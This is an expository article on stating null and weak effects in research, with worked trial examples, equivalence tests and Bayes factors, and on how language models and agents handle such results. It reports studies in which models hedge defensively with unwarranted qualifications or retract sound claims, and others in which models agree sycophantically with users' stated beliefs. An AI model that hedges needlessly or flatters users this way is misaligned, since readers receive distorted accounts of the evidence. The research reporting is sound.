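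The clearest result is the gap between random examples and the ordinary chatbot. Other comparisons are weaker. The difference between examples that fitted the guess (8.4%) and examples that contradicted it (14.1%) was not significant. Batista and Griffiths also describe the ordinary chatbot as equivalent to the one that confirmed guesses, but their margin for equivalence was 11.9 percentage points, twice the ordinary chatbot's discovery rate, so this null result is barely informative about discovery. More people dropped out before the final confidence rating in the random condition (16.1%) than in the confirming one (1.8%), which may have affected the averages.

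The number puzzles in this experiment are very different from clinical trials, and no participant had to interpret a null result. But the same reasoning applies when somebody who believes in a drug asks a model what hid the drug's benefit. The model suggests missed doses, a low dose and a short follow-up because they are all compatible with that belief. The recovery counts are still the only data, even though three explanations may feel like three pieces of evidence.

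### When cheap analysis removes false findings

The same tools make it easier to check results, and agents have quickly become better at this. *REPRO-Bench* (July 2025) reported that its best agent judged the reproducibility of social science papers with 36.6% accuracy. In 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code, given the original code and data, fully reproduced every paper that used Python, 75% of those that used R and 71% of those that used Stata. Codex fully reproduced 25%, 42% and 29%, respectively. The two studies set different tasks, so their results are only roughly comparable.

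Kohler and colleagues gave agents the data and a description of the methods for 48 papers, but withheld the original code, the results and the papers themselves. The agents could largely recover the published results, though some models did much better than others. Few human researchers would rebuild 48 analyses just to check whether the results can be reproduced.

The number of false findings this removes depends on what the agent checks. In the example with a 30% error rate, searching accounts for 225 of the 270 false findings, because ordinary testing would have produced 45. Running every reasonable specification could expose many of those 225, since they depend on particular choices. The other 45 are flukes in the data, so an agent that reruns the original analysis will reproduce them.

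New data can remove both kinds of false finding. If researchers tested all 350 findings again on fresh samples, with 80% power and a true 5% error rate, about 64 real effects and 14 false ones would survive, cutting the false share from 77% to 17%. But an agent at a computer can't recruit patients. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that in biology and medicine, agents can try new models of existing data in minutes, but only an experiment can test whether a pattern is real. Faster analysis therefore speeds up the claims more than the strongest checks on them.

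Agents could also make null results easier to report. Researchers often leave them unpublished because writing them up takes weeks and journals rarely accept them. If an agent did most of the writing, researchers could post all 875 null results from the original example alongside the 125 findings. Readers could then judge each finding knowing that 125 of 1,000 tests had produced one, when chance alone would produce about 50. Anthropic's survey found more working papers among agent users, but it didn't record how many of them reported null results.

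## How strongly should a weak or absent effect be stated?

Posting every null result would help readers only if each one came with an accurate description. "No significant effect" won't do, because it fits a trial that settled a question as well as one that settled nothing. An analyst or a model can write a better sentence by working through six steps:

1. Give the estimate in units that matter to a decision, such as extra recoveries per 100 patients.
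2. Give its confidence interval.
3. Compare both ends of the interval with the smallest effect of interest, fixed before anyone saw the data.
4. Count the analyses tried, and widen the interval to allow for them.
5. Consider how plausible the effect was before the study.
6. Choose wording that fits the answers to the first five steps.

The fourth step needs a record of everything the analyst ran. If the analyst is an agent, the count of analyses should come from its saved code, because agents are poor judges of how stable their own conclusions are.

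### Two untidier trials

In the drug trials so far, both groups recovered at exactly the same rate, which would be very unlikely in practice. Suppose two more trials of the drug give these results.

| | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 46 of 100 | 4,010 of 10,000 |
| Recovered without it | 40 of 100 | 4,000 of 10,000 |
| Estimated effect | +6 points | +0.1 points |
| Standard error | 7.0 points | 0.69 points |
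| 95% confidence interval | −7.7 to +19.7 | −1.3 to +1.5 |
| p-value for "no effect" | 0.39 | 0.89 |

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true effect by chance. For two recovery rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ patients, it is

s = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

Doctors would prescribe the drug only for a benefit of at least 5 points. Trial A's interval includes both benefits and harms of that size, so its result is an underpowered null. Trial B's interval lies well within 5 points of zero, so its result is an informative null.

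Suppose the doctors had compared 20 outcomes, including recovery. The Bonferroni correction replaces the 95% interval with a 99.75% one. Trial B's interval widens to between −2.0 and +2.2 points, which still excludes any effect that would matter. Trial A's interval widens to between −15 and +27 points.

The two ends of an interval can also support different conclusions. *Two Kinds of Nothing* works through a regression of a company outcome on a rating, where a change of 0.02 per rating step would matter. The interval runs from −0.018 to +0.034, so the data rule out a harm large enough to matter but not a benefit of that size. If an author writes "no effect", the reader can't tell that such a benefit is still possible.

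### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

The method depends on the third step, and no formula gives the number. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain, where patients mark their pain on a line 100 mm long. They report feeling "slightly better" instead of "equal" starting at a difference of 9 mm, so 9 mm is a sensible minimum for a treatment that aims to make patients feel better.

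Researchers repeating an earlier study sometimes use a different rule, called "small telescopes". They take the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting, and check whether the new data rule out an effect that large. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, which reports an attempt to replicate a brain-stimulation experiment, explains that passing this test would mean the original study was too small to detect the effect reliably, not that the effect is absent. For a trial with 100 patients per group, the rule gives a bound of about 11 points, so a result could pass the test even if the drug has a benefit that doctors would want.

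When nobody has supplied a bound for what counts as a negligible effect, a model should not make one up. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific agents, includes a sample agent plan that handles this well. The request mentioned "negligible effects" without defining the term. The agent proposed to treat a non-significant test only as a lack of evidence for an excess, and wrote that a formal claim of equivalence would need an outside justification for the margin, "which I will not invent". This is one plan, written before any analysis, so it shows only that an agent can write this way.

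### Equivalence tests

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming no effect, and an underpowered study often fails to reject that assumption. An equivalence test starts by assuming an effect large enough to matter, so the study has to provide evidence against one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends a version called TOST ("two one-sided tests"). As *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* describes it, the analyst makes this assumption once for each direction of the effect and tries to reject it both times.

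With an estimate d, a standard error s and a smallest effect of interest Δ, the two test statistics are

z₁ = (d − Δ)/s  and  z₂ = (d + Δ)/s

At the 5% level, the analyst can reject a benefit of Δ or more if z₁ is below −1.645, and a harm of Δ or more if z₂ is above 1.645. The analyst can claim equivalence only after rejecting both.

| With Δ = 5 points | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ (benefit of 5 or more) | 0.14, p = 0.56 | −7.1, p < 0.001 |
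| z₂ (harm of 5 or more) | 1.57, p = 0.058 | 7.4, p < 0.001 |
| Equivalent? | Not shown | Yes |

The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. Trial B's 90% interval runs from −1.0 to +1.2 points, so it would pass with any bound above about 1.2. Trial A could not have passed with a bound of 5, whatever its estimate, because at recovery rates near 40% its 90% interval extends more than 11 points either side of the estimate. If the drug does nothing, a trial needs about 1,650 patients in each group for an 80% chance of passing with that bound, slightly more than the 1,500 or so needed for the same chance of detecting a real benefit of 5 points.

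A result is inconclusive when it fails both the equivalence test and the ordinary significance test, as Trial A does. A result can also pass both. For example, with a million patients in each group, a difference of 0.3 points would be highly significant but far too small to matter to a prescribing doctor.

### Bayes factors

The Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. *Evidence against vs. in favour of a null hypothesis* defines the version that favours the null as

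Bayes factor for the null = likelihood of the finding under the null / likelihood of the finding under the alternative

A Bayes factor of 1 means that the data fit the null and alternative hypotheses equally well. By a common convention, values up to 3 count as anecdotal evidence, 3 to 10 as moderate and above 10 as strong. *Phasic modulation of visual representations during sustained attention* applies this convention to non-significant results from ten participants.

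"There is an effect" doesn't predict anything until somebody specifies which effects are likely. This specification is called a prior. Suppose the drug might help or harm, small effects are more likely than large ones, and effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation τ of 10 points. Then

Bayes factor for the null = √(1 + τ²/s²) × exp[−(d²/2) × (1/s² − 1/(s² + τ²))]

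For Trial A, the square root is 1.75 and the exponential is 0.78, so the Bayes factor is about 1.4, which barely distinguishes no effect from the alternative. For Trial B, they are 14.5 and 0.99, so the Bayes factor is about 14, which is strong evidence for no effect over the alternative.

In *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, Dienes (2014) argues that a non-significant result supports no conclusion until the researcher adds a power calculation, an interval or a Bayes factor. He prefers the Bayes factor because it uses the data to judge whether a study was sensitive enough, and doesn't require a smallest effect of interest. *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research* examined 55 published non-significant effects. Of these, 20% had a Bayes factor that favoured no effect by more than 3 to 1, and 76% were inconclusive.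 More of the inconclusive results leaned towards an effect (26) than towards none (12). The papers that published these effects had often reported non-significant results as showing no association, or not discussed them.

The fifth step is to multiply the prior odds by the Bayes factor, which gives the new odds. If nine in ten drugs like this one do nothing, the odds of no effect start at 9 to 1. Trial A raises the probability of no effect from 90% to about 92%, and Trial B raises it to about 99%. Someone who concludes from Trial A that the drug is probably useless may be right, but they already had almost all of their evidence before the trial.

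### How much depends on the prior?

A sceptic can fairly object that the 10 points came from nowhere. Other choices give different answers.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Trial A: Bayes factor for no effect | Trial B: Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 points | 1.1 | 7.2 |
| 10 points | 1.4 | 14 |
| 20 points | 2.2 | 29 |
| 50 points | 5.0 | 71 |

The prior in the bottom row, with a standard deviation of 50 points, gives most of its weight to enormous effects, so any modest result looks like support for the null. An analyst who wanted "moderate evidence of no effect" from Trial A could get it by choosing that prior. Other assumptions make the same data slightly favour a benefit. The factor is about 1.1 for a prior that has the 10-point spread but assumes the drug can only help, and 1.4 when a benefit of exactly 5 points is compared with no effect.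 None of these figures is strong enough to support a firm claim, so Trial A remains "inconclusive" under every reasonable choice in the table. Trial B's label ranges from borderline to strong depending on the prior, but its equivalence test doesn't use one.

*On Bayes factors for hypothesis tests* argues that significance tests can fairly be criticised for failing to measure evidence for the null only if they leave the alternative unspecified, and that Bayesian methods also need a specified alternative. An equivalence test needs a margin Δ, a power calculation needs an effect size, and a Bayes factor needs a prior. Researchers should report their choice and show how a different one would change the result.

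A model could propose the prior, but its figures need checking. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models to estimate population statistics, such as disease rates, with 95% intervals. The intervals were too narrow, and more reasoning didn't always help. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested how models revise their beliefs. Larger models followed the theorem more consistently, but every model revised its beliefs too little in response to evidence. It is safer to have a model suggest a few priors and then calculate the Bayes factors with code.

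### "No evidence of an effect" and "evidence of no effect"

The best-known wording of this distinction is the title of a 1995 note by the medical statisticians Altman and Bland, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. Trials A and B give a numerical example.

Suppose the drug's effect could be any size, with the same 10-point prior and no special weight on zero. The probability of a benefit above 5 points is 31% before either trial and 43% after Trial A. A reader told that Trial A found "no evidence of an effect" would probably lower their opinion of the drug, although the data should have raised it slightly. After Trial B, the probability is practically zero, so only Trial B provides evidence that the drug has no useful effect.

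Published conclusions often ignore the difference. In *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004), Altman and Bland criticise a trial that concluded that removing children's adenoids was not effective against ear infections. The trial's confidence interval included a reduction of 18 percentage points in the risk of further infections. The researchers had been looking for a 25% reduction. If they meant 25 percentage points, the trial did rule out the benefit it was designed to find, and the remaining question is whether parents would care about a reduction of 18 points. Stating the smallest effect of interest would have made that question explicit. The same problem occurs in economics. *Two Kinds of Nothing* cites Fitzgerald's audit of 135 economics papers that claimed null results, of which between one third and two thirds could not rule out economically important effects.

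### The sentence each trial supports

| | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | "Recovery was 6 points higher with the drug (95% interval −8 to +20). The trial was too small to distinguish a useful benefit from no effect or harm." | "Recovery was 0.1 points higher with the drug (95% interval −1.3 to +1.5). The trial rules out an average benefit of 5 points or more." |
| Overstated | "The drug does not improve recovery." | "The trial proves that the drug has no effect at all." |
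| Understated | "The trial tells us nothing about the drug." | "The trial found no significant benefit, and larger studies are needed." |

A second overstatement about Trial A, in the opposite direction, is that "the drug showed a promising trend towards better recovery". The estimate is positive, but if the drug had no effect, about two in five trials would still produce a difference at least this large in either direction.

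The understatements also do harm. Trial A excludes a benefit above 20 points, which matters if someone has claimed a larger one. The call for larger studies after Trial B could lead researchers to enroll another 20,000 patients to answer a question that Trial B already answered.

Some experts would accept blunter wording. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) reports that the statistician Frank Harrell offered "The money was spent" as the most brutally honest summary of an underpowered study. Martin Burton, writing for Cochrane UK, part of a network that reviews medical evidence, accepts saying that a treatment "does not work" when a large body of evidence rules out all but a trivially small effect. That is reasonable advice for a leaflet, but a research summary should keep the numerical estimate because readers may disagree about what is trivial.

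### A scale of wording

There is no official scale for turning intervals into words. The scale below applies the six steps with a smallest effect of interest of 5 points, and assumes a well-designed study.

| Wording | Evidence required | Example interval |
|---|---|---|
| "An effect of 5 points or more is ruled out" | After allowing for every analysis tried, the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 | −1.3 to +1.5 |
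| "A benefit of 5 points or more is ruled out, but harm is not" | The upper end is below +5, but the lower end is below −5 | −9 to +3 |
| "Inconclusive" | The interval includes zero and a benefit that would matter | −8 to +20 |
| "Suggested" | The interval excludes zero, but the analysis was unplanned or doesn't survive correction for the others | +1 to +15 |
| "Supported" | The interval from a planned analysis excludes zero after correction, and other reasonable specifications agree | +2 to +12 |
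| "Well supported" | The whole interval is above +5, and an independent study agrees | +6 to +12 |

"Supported" means that there is a benefit, and a separate sentence should state whether it is big enough to matter. An interval from +2 to +12 doesn't show whether it is.

An interval from +1 to +15 implies a p-value of 0.025, but with the 10-point prior, the Bayes factor is only about 3 to 1 in favour of an effect. This supports the strict requirements for "suggested". *Cognitive control in media multitaskers* cites an analysis of 855 published tests in which 70% of the results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 had Bayes factors below 3 to 1.

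A scale with six grades still has boundaries, and many statisticians think boundaries are the problem. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) argues that sorting results into two categories leads researchers to read one as "a difference" and the other as "no difference". Suppose another trial the size of Trial A finds 54 recoveries with the drug and 40 without. Its estimated effect, 14 percentage points, differs from Trial A's 6 by less than one standard error of the difference (p = 0.42). A journalist might still report that the two trials conflict, because the new result is significant (p = 0.045) and Trial A's isn't.

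The usual alternative is to report estimates and intervals without a verdict. This helps, though readers can still turn an interval into a verdict by checking whether it includes zero. *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (2020) cites studies that found this habit with confidence intervals, although in one experiment only a small fraction of participants treated evidence as all or nothing. Doctors also have to decide whether to prescribe, which requires a threshold. *Two Kinds of Nothing* points out that anyone who reads a non-significant result as "no effect" is already using a threshold, set wherever the interval happened to end. Readers can at least dispute a threshold deliberately set at 5 points. Writers should still report the interval beside the label, so that readers can see that an upper limit of 4.9 is little different from 5.1.

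### When can the sentence include a mechanism?

A claim about a mechanism needs its own evidence. "The drug raised recovery by reducing inflammation" can be true only if the drug raised recovery, so it can't be more probable than "the drug raised recovery". It should therefore never get a higher grade on the scale, and will usually get a lower one.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) treats a claim as a hypothesis with a strength, a boundary and a status such as "possible" or "demonstrated", and argues that calibration means adjusting all three along with the mechanism. Adding "may" to an unsupported mechanism adjusts only one of these. Sometimes it is better to remove the mechanism and state the remaining association firmly.

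The summary of an inconclusive result shouldn't include a mechanism, because there may be no effect to explain. The mechanism can appear later as a reason for further work: "If a larger trial finds a benefit, reduced inflammation would be one explanation to test. We did not measure inflammation." After an informative null, the writer can suggest why there was no benefit: "The dose may have been too low, but we have no blood measurements to check this." Both examples put the conjecture in a separate sentence after the verdict and name the missing measurement. If the effect is at least "supported", the mechanism can appear closer to the main finding, but it should keep its own label until a study tests it directly.

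### Do models' words match the strength of the evidence?

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have tested models on null results ranging from very imprecise to very precise and compared the models' wording with the results' uncertainty intervals. Balani and Panda came closest. They tested one summary at each extreme and found that models under pressure claimed too confidently that there was no effect. Other recent studies cover parts of the task.

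*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine models could express numbers in words. Each model saw 100 predicted probabilities for an event such as a flood, then chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The score, from 0 to 1, is higher when models use stronger phrases for larger numbers and lower when they leave phrases unused.

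GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but only 0.37 on uncertainty, where no other model did better. All nine models used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", no matter how tightly the predictions clustered. Giving them the summary statistics didn't help, so the problem wasn't arithmetic. This matters for null results because Trials A and B differ mainly in their uncertainty.

The score of 0.37 probably makes GPT-5.4 look worse than it is. A model that put every case in the right order but used only three of the seven phrases would score 0.56. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured uncertainty by the spread of the predictions, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The test also covered limited levels of uncertainty. For probabilities near 50%, the widest predictions had a 95% range of about ±14 points and the narrowest about ±3. A cautious person might call all of these "somewhat certain",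 and none was as precise as Trial B.

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested how well 22 open-weight models could grade the evidence behind clinical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Without examples, the typical model was right 22% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity reached 47%, which suggests that this activity contained information about the strength of the evidence that was missing from the models' answers.

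The comparison is less dramatic than it sounds. Nearly half of the test claims were graded "low", so a program that always answered "low" would have scored 48.5% and beaten the classifier. The classifier had also trained on more than 14,000 graded examples and learned largely from their wording. The models saw only a short claim with no study attached, which gives even a careful reader little basis for a grade. However, the models' grades had almost no correlation with the true ones (−0.03), and the share of "low" claims can't explain that. The right answer was "can't tell", but the format didn't offer it.

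Models do better when they can read the study. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on research papers about microbes that may cause cancer. Every model rated the strength of the evidence much as the experts did, though GPT-5 tended to be slightly stricter and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash slightly more lenient. But a paper's wording can still mislead a model, as the spun abstracts in *Caught in the Web of Words* did. Models specialised in medicine spotted the spin with 63% accuracy, no better than general open-weight models at 64%.

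Another model can misread even a well-chosen word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models assign higher probabilities than people do to phrases about likelihood, whether positive or negative. If one model writes that a useful benefit is "unlikely" and a second model summarises the report, the summary may make the benefit seem more probable than the original wording was meant to. Giving the range, "between −1.3 and +1.5 points", reduces the risk of this misreading.

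### Can a statement be too cautious?

A model that adds a caveat to every sentence will rarely make a false claim, but readers will learn nothing from its caveats. Recent GPT models have moved in this direction. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from pre-ChatGPT computer science papers to hold up under peer review. The researchers then counted qualifications that the supplied text did not support, such as a statement that the gains "do not by themselves establish" a conclusion.

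In paragraphs that analysed results, the human authors used 0.04 qualifications per 100 words. The rate was the same in GPT-4o's revisions, 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's, 0.47 in GPT-5.5's and 1.30 in GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6 Astra also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims, which the other models almost never did. The qualifications disappeared when the request was only to polish the text, returned when it was for scientific accuracy, and were most frequent when it mentioned a reviewer's likely concerns.

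Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students checked a set of GPT-6 Astra's revisions against the full papers and agreed that 18 of the changes withdrew a claim. Both considered 13 of these retractions warranted and only one unnecessary. Added qualifications were warranted less often. Of 60 from three models, both students judged 16 warranted, 36 redundant and 3 wrong.

AI reviewers rewarded hedging. When Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifications from revised paragraphs, two reviewing models lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 on a scale from 1 to 10, though some of that drop may reflect other content lost in the cuts. Four human readers compared lightly polished paragraphs with defensive ones. They found the defensive versions harder to read and their writers less certain (3.4 out of 5, against 4.4 for the polished versions). Four readers are too few to generalise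 from, but if developers train models on AI reviewers' scores, the models could learn to hedge more than people want.

The paragraphs weren't chosen for null results, but defensive writing could also misrepresent Trial B. A model might write that the trial "does not by itself establish that the drug lacks a useful benefit", which would make an informative null result sound inconclusive. A useful caveat identifies something the data leave open. For Trial B, it could be "effects smaller than 1.5 points remain possible" or "the average could hide a benefit in some patients". "Further research is needed" isn't a useful caveat, because it could be said of any trial.

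## What reduces invented effects and explanations?

Users can word a request differently, set the rules of an analysis before it starts, or check the result afterwards. Developers can train models to choose better statistical tests. Researchers have tried each approach against sycophancy or statistical errors, but they have not measured its effect on fabricated explanations of null results, so any benefit there is inferred.

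### Asking instead of telling

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested how wording affects sycophancy. They started with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."). Other versions took the opposite position or attributed the view to "the user", for a total of 440 prompts. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every prompt ten times. Two models graded each answer from 0 to 15 for excessive agreement, flattery and similar behaviour.

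Questions drew almost no sycophancy. The study's estimates imply that using a plain statement instead of a question multiplied the odds of a higher sycophancy score by about 16. Presenting the statement as a belief multiplied the odds by another 2.4, but presenting it as a conviction rather than a belief raised them by only about 10%.

The grading probably exaggerates the benefit of asking, because a neutral question expresses no view for the model to agree with or flatter. The topics also had no correct answers, so the scores can't measure accuracy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary leaves prompts with a correct answer to future work.

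Dubois and colleagues then tried turning users' statements into questions automatically. In one version, the model rewrote the statement as a question and then answered it. In the other, a separate model rewrote the statement, so the answering model never received the user's belief. The table gives the odds of a higher sycophancy score, calculated from the study's estimates, with the control set to 1.

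| What happened before the answer | Relative odds |
|---|---|
| The model repeated the statement (control) | 1 |
| It repeated the statement and had an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.54 |
| It rewrote the statement as a question | 0.38 |
| A separate model rewrote the statement as a question | 0.19 |

This remedy would miss loaded questions. The instruction told the model to repeat any input that was already a question, so "Why did the drug raise recovery?" would go through unchanged. A rewrite also has to remove the presupposition. Take this request about the small drug trial:

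> I'm convinced the drug works. Use the trial data to show the benefit, and explain what hid it.

A neutral version would be:

> Did recovery differ between the two groups? Give the difference and its 95% interval. Do the data support a benefit of 5 points or more, rule one out, or leave the question open?

The second version leaves out the user's conviction, the instruction to show a benefit, and the assumption that something hid the benefit. It also states the smallest effect of interest and makes "inconclusive" an acceptable answer. The user can ask about causes later, once it is clear whether there is an effect to explain.

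Describing earlier research in a request can also steer a model. Liu gave three agents the same 160 simulated series of investment returns under three sets of instructions. One set was neutral, another added a sentence saying that prior research indicated a real signal, and the third added a sentence saying that timing the market was very unlikely to work. The table shows how often each agent claimed its model would beat the benchmark.

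| Agent | Sceptical sentence | Neutral | Optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

An agent's verdict can reasonably shift somewhat in response to earlier evidence, because that evidence should affect an analyst's beliefs. But a reader who knows the same research may then count it twice. It is safer to ask what the data show on their own and combine that with earlier evidence in a separate step.

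### Fixing the rules in advance

Even when the request is neutral, an agent can decide what counts as success after seeing the results. Liu's one-sentence rule about the standard of evidence addressed this. With the rule, 100 claims of success disappeared in the series with nothing to predict, and no new ones appeared.

A rule helps only if the agent applies it. After Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to favour supporting results, it rarely quoted the rules in its own plans. A short script that reads the estimates and applies the rule would remove the agent's discretion over whether to apply it, but someone would still have to choose the rule and check that the estimates are valid.

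Researchers usually make such commitments by preregistering a study before they collect data. This works because nobody can tailor a plan to data that don't exist yet. That protection disappears when a language model produces the data, for example by labelling texts, because a researcher can try 50 prompts, keep the one that gives the desired effect, preregister it and run it again.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the study for a model that nobody has yet released:

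1. Settle the prompts, settings and statistical test on current models.
2. Preregister them, with a rule for which future models qualify. The rule might name model families and set a maximum price or rate of unusable answers, and outsiders must be able to apply it.
3. Wait for the first qualifying release.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before the public had access to such tools. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of consecutive daily food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. No intervention took place between the two days, and the second day was no more likely to have fewer calories. They ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on models from four companies, then checked whether each false result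 recurred on the next model released.

| Claim | True value | Counted as a false result | Did not recur on the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote some of the reviews | 0% | 3% or more | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| The second day had fewer calories | 50% | 53% or more | 32 of 44 (73%) |

Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment in March 2026. Six of the seven combinations that had produced a false result on the previous model did not produce one on Grok 4.20, the first eligible new model.

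The 53% threshold is so low that a model guessing at random on 100 pairs would reach it about 31% of the time. Only two results on the diary task reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. Most of the false results on that task were therefore small deviations that might have disappeared on a new test.

For the diaries, 15 of the 18 models with usable results produced at least one false result, so a researcher who searched the 11 combinations would usually have found one. A combination that had produced a false result on one model did so on the next in 12 of 44 cases (27%), close to the 24% rate across all combinations and models. Committing to a combination in advance removed most of the advantage of searching, but did not make the models more accurate.

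Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about 10 days for the next eligible model. In a test with real effects added to the diary data, the next model detected them about as reliably as a second run of the same model did. A dishonest researcher could still register many versions and report only the one that worked, but registries can flag near-duplicates and make registrations public.

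This method protects against searching for a prompt but not against searching a finished dataset, because a newer model analysing a completed drug trial will receive the same patient data, with the same flukes. In that case, it helps to commit to a specification and decision rule before anyone examines the outcomes. Preregistration also can't correct a mistake that successive models share.

### Training agents to choose a valid test

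A plan made in advance can still specify the wrong test. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a benchmark that measures how often agents choose a valid test. Each of its 425 tasks gives the agent a scientific question, a dataset and a description of the data, but not the method. The agent must choose a test, run it in the statistical language R, and report a p-value and a decision. The researchers compare both with the results of a reference analysis that experts have checked.

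Many tasks contain traps such as extreme values or observations that aren't independent. In one, GPT-5.4 had to test whether tumours with more mutations also had a higher proportion of cancer cells in the sample. It noticed several extreme values but still used ordinary linear regression. The code ran correctly, but those few points produced a highly significant result, and the agent reported a false discovery. A test based on ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values, found no significant association.

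Miao and colleagues trained their own agent, Fisher-R1, to avoid such mistakes. They generated 8,642 practice tasks with known answers, including tasks with no effect. An existing Qwen model first learned from worked analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, keeping only those that matched the known answers. It then practised by itself and earned a reward for each valid attempt:

reward = 0.9 × e^(−|z − z*|) + 0.1 × (1 if the decision is correct, otherwise 0)

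z is the agent's p-value converted to a number of standard errors, and z* is the same figure for the correct p-value. The formula treats all values above 5 as 5. If the correct p-value is 0.39, as in Trial A, an agent that reports 0.60 earns about 0.74, while one that reports 0.045 earns about 0.29. The agent's decision matters little because that part of the reward depends mainly on whether the decision agrees with the agent's own p-value.

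The table gives average success on a single attempt. "Close p-value" means the decision was right and the p-value was within 0.5 standard errors of the correct one.

| Agent | Easy tasks: right decision | Easy tasks: close p-value | Hard tasks: right decision | Hard tasks: close p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen 7B, before training | 61.4% | 36.3% | 37.5% | 13.2% |
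| Fisher-R1 7B | 87.0% | 65.7% | 63.4% | 30.6% |
| Qwen 14B, before training | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1 14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

Training helped, but imitation alone was not enough. After learning from Claude's examples, the smaller model made the right decision on 51.6% of easy tasks, fewer than before. Its accuracy rose to 87.0% after the stage that rewarded correct results.

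Some of the improvement came from the smaller model completing more of its work. With each task run once, its operational failures fell from 185 before training to 36 afterwards. It also chose the wrong test less often, with the rate falling from about 21% to 7% of runs without an operational failure.

Even so, the larger Fisher-R1 made the wrong decision on about a third of hard tasks. The scores also combine tasks with and without a significant effect, so we can't tell whether the agent invented fewer effects or missed fewer real ones. Each task involves a single hypothesis at the 5% level, and the agent doesn't have to correct for multiple tests or judge whether an effect is large enough to matter. An agent could do well on P-Bench and still mislead its user by running 20 valid tests and reporting only one.

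### Null controls and repeated runs

Users who can't retrain a model can test it by running it repeatedly on their own data and on a shuffled copy. The main drawback is the number of runs. Rewolinski and colleagues used 200 for each dataset, though for most datasets far fewer runs on the real data would have been enough.

These checks can't detect a bias in the data. Suppose doctors gave a drug mainly to healthier patients. The real records would show better recovery among treated patients, and shuffling would remove that difference. An agent that mistook the difference for a benefit of the drug would pass both checks.

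Repeated runs also give the user more results to choose from. A user who stopped at the first "yes" could have claimed an effect in any of the 11 datasets. The report should therefore give the number of runs and the spread of their conclusions.

### Reporting every specification

The same applies to specifications within a run. Correcting for multiple tests requires a complete log, which is easy to keep because agents can save every script automatically.

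Some researchers go further with a multiverse analysis, which runs many defensible combinations of analytic choices, including any they would not otherwise have tried. This can make a null result more convincing. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, 2026) describes a study of whether birth order affects personality traits such as risk taking. For almost all the traits, the vast majority of combinations showed no significant difference. The results also showed which combinations a researcher could have picked to claim a difference.

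Rohrer and colleagues nevertheless warn against taking such analyses too seriously. An early example had up to 210 specifications, but recent ones have had thousands to billions, and few readers can check even hundreds. A researcher can also produce 500 similar results by making small changes to one bad model, so the most common result isn't necessarily the most likely to be right, though readers may assume it is.

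The plots in Krähmer and Young's *Visualizing vastness* (2026) partly address the problem of volume by displaying thousands of specifications and showing which choices cause the results to differ. Researchers must still decide which specifications to include, and two groups that analysed the same three datasets on teenagers' well-being and digital technology disagreed about this. One group concluded that any association was small, while the other made different choices and found a substantial negative association between girls' social media use and their well-being.

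Mixing good and bad models can also make a sound result look fragile. LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025) reports a reanalysis of a prominent study that had found large variation between specifications. Rohrer and colleagues explain that much of this variation came from the many models that were no longer justified once Auspurg specified exactly which quantity they should estimate. The 29 teams that analysed the red-card data also disagree much less if one keeps only the analyses that plausibly estimate the same quantity.

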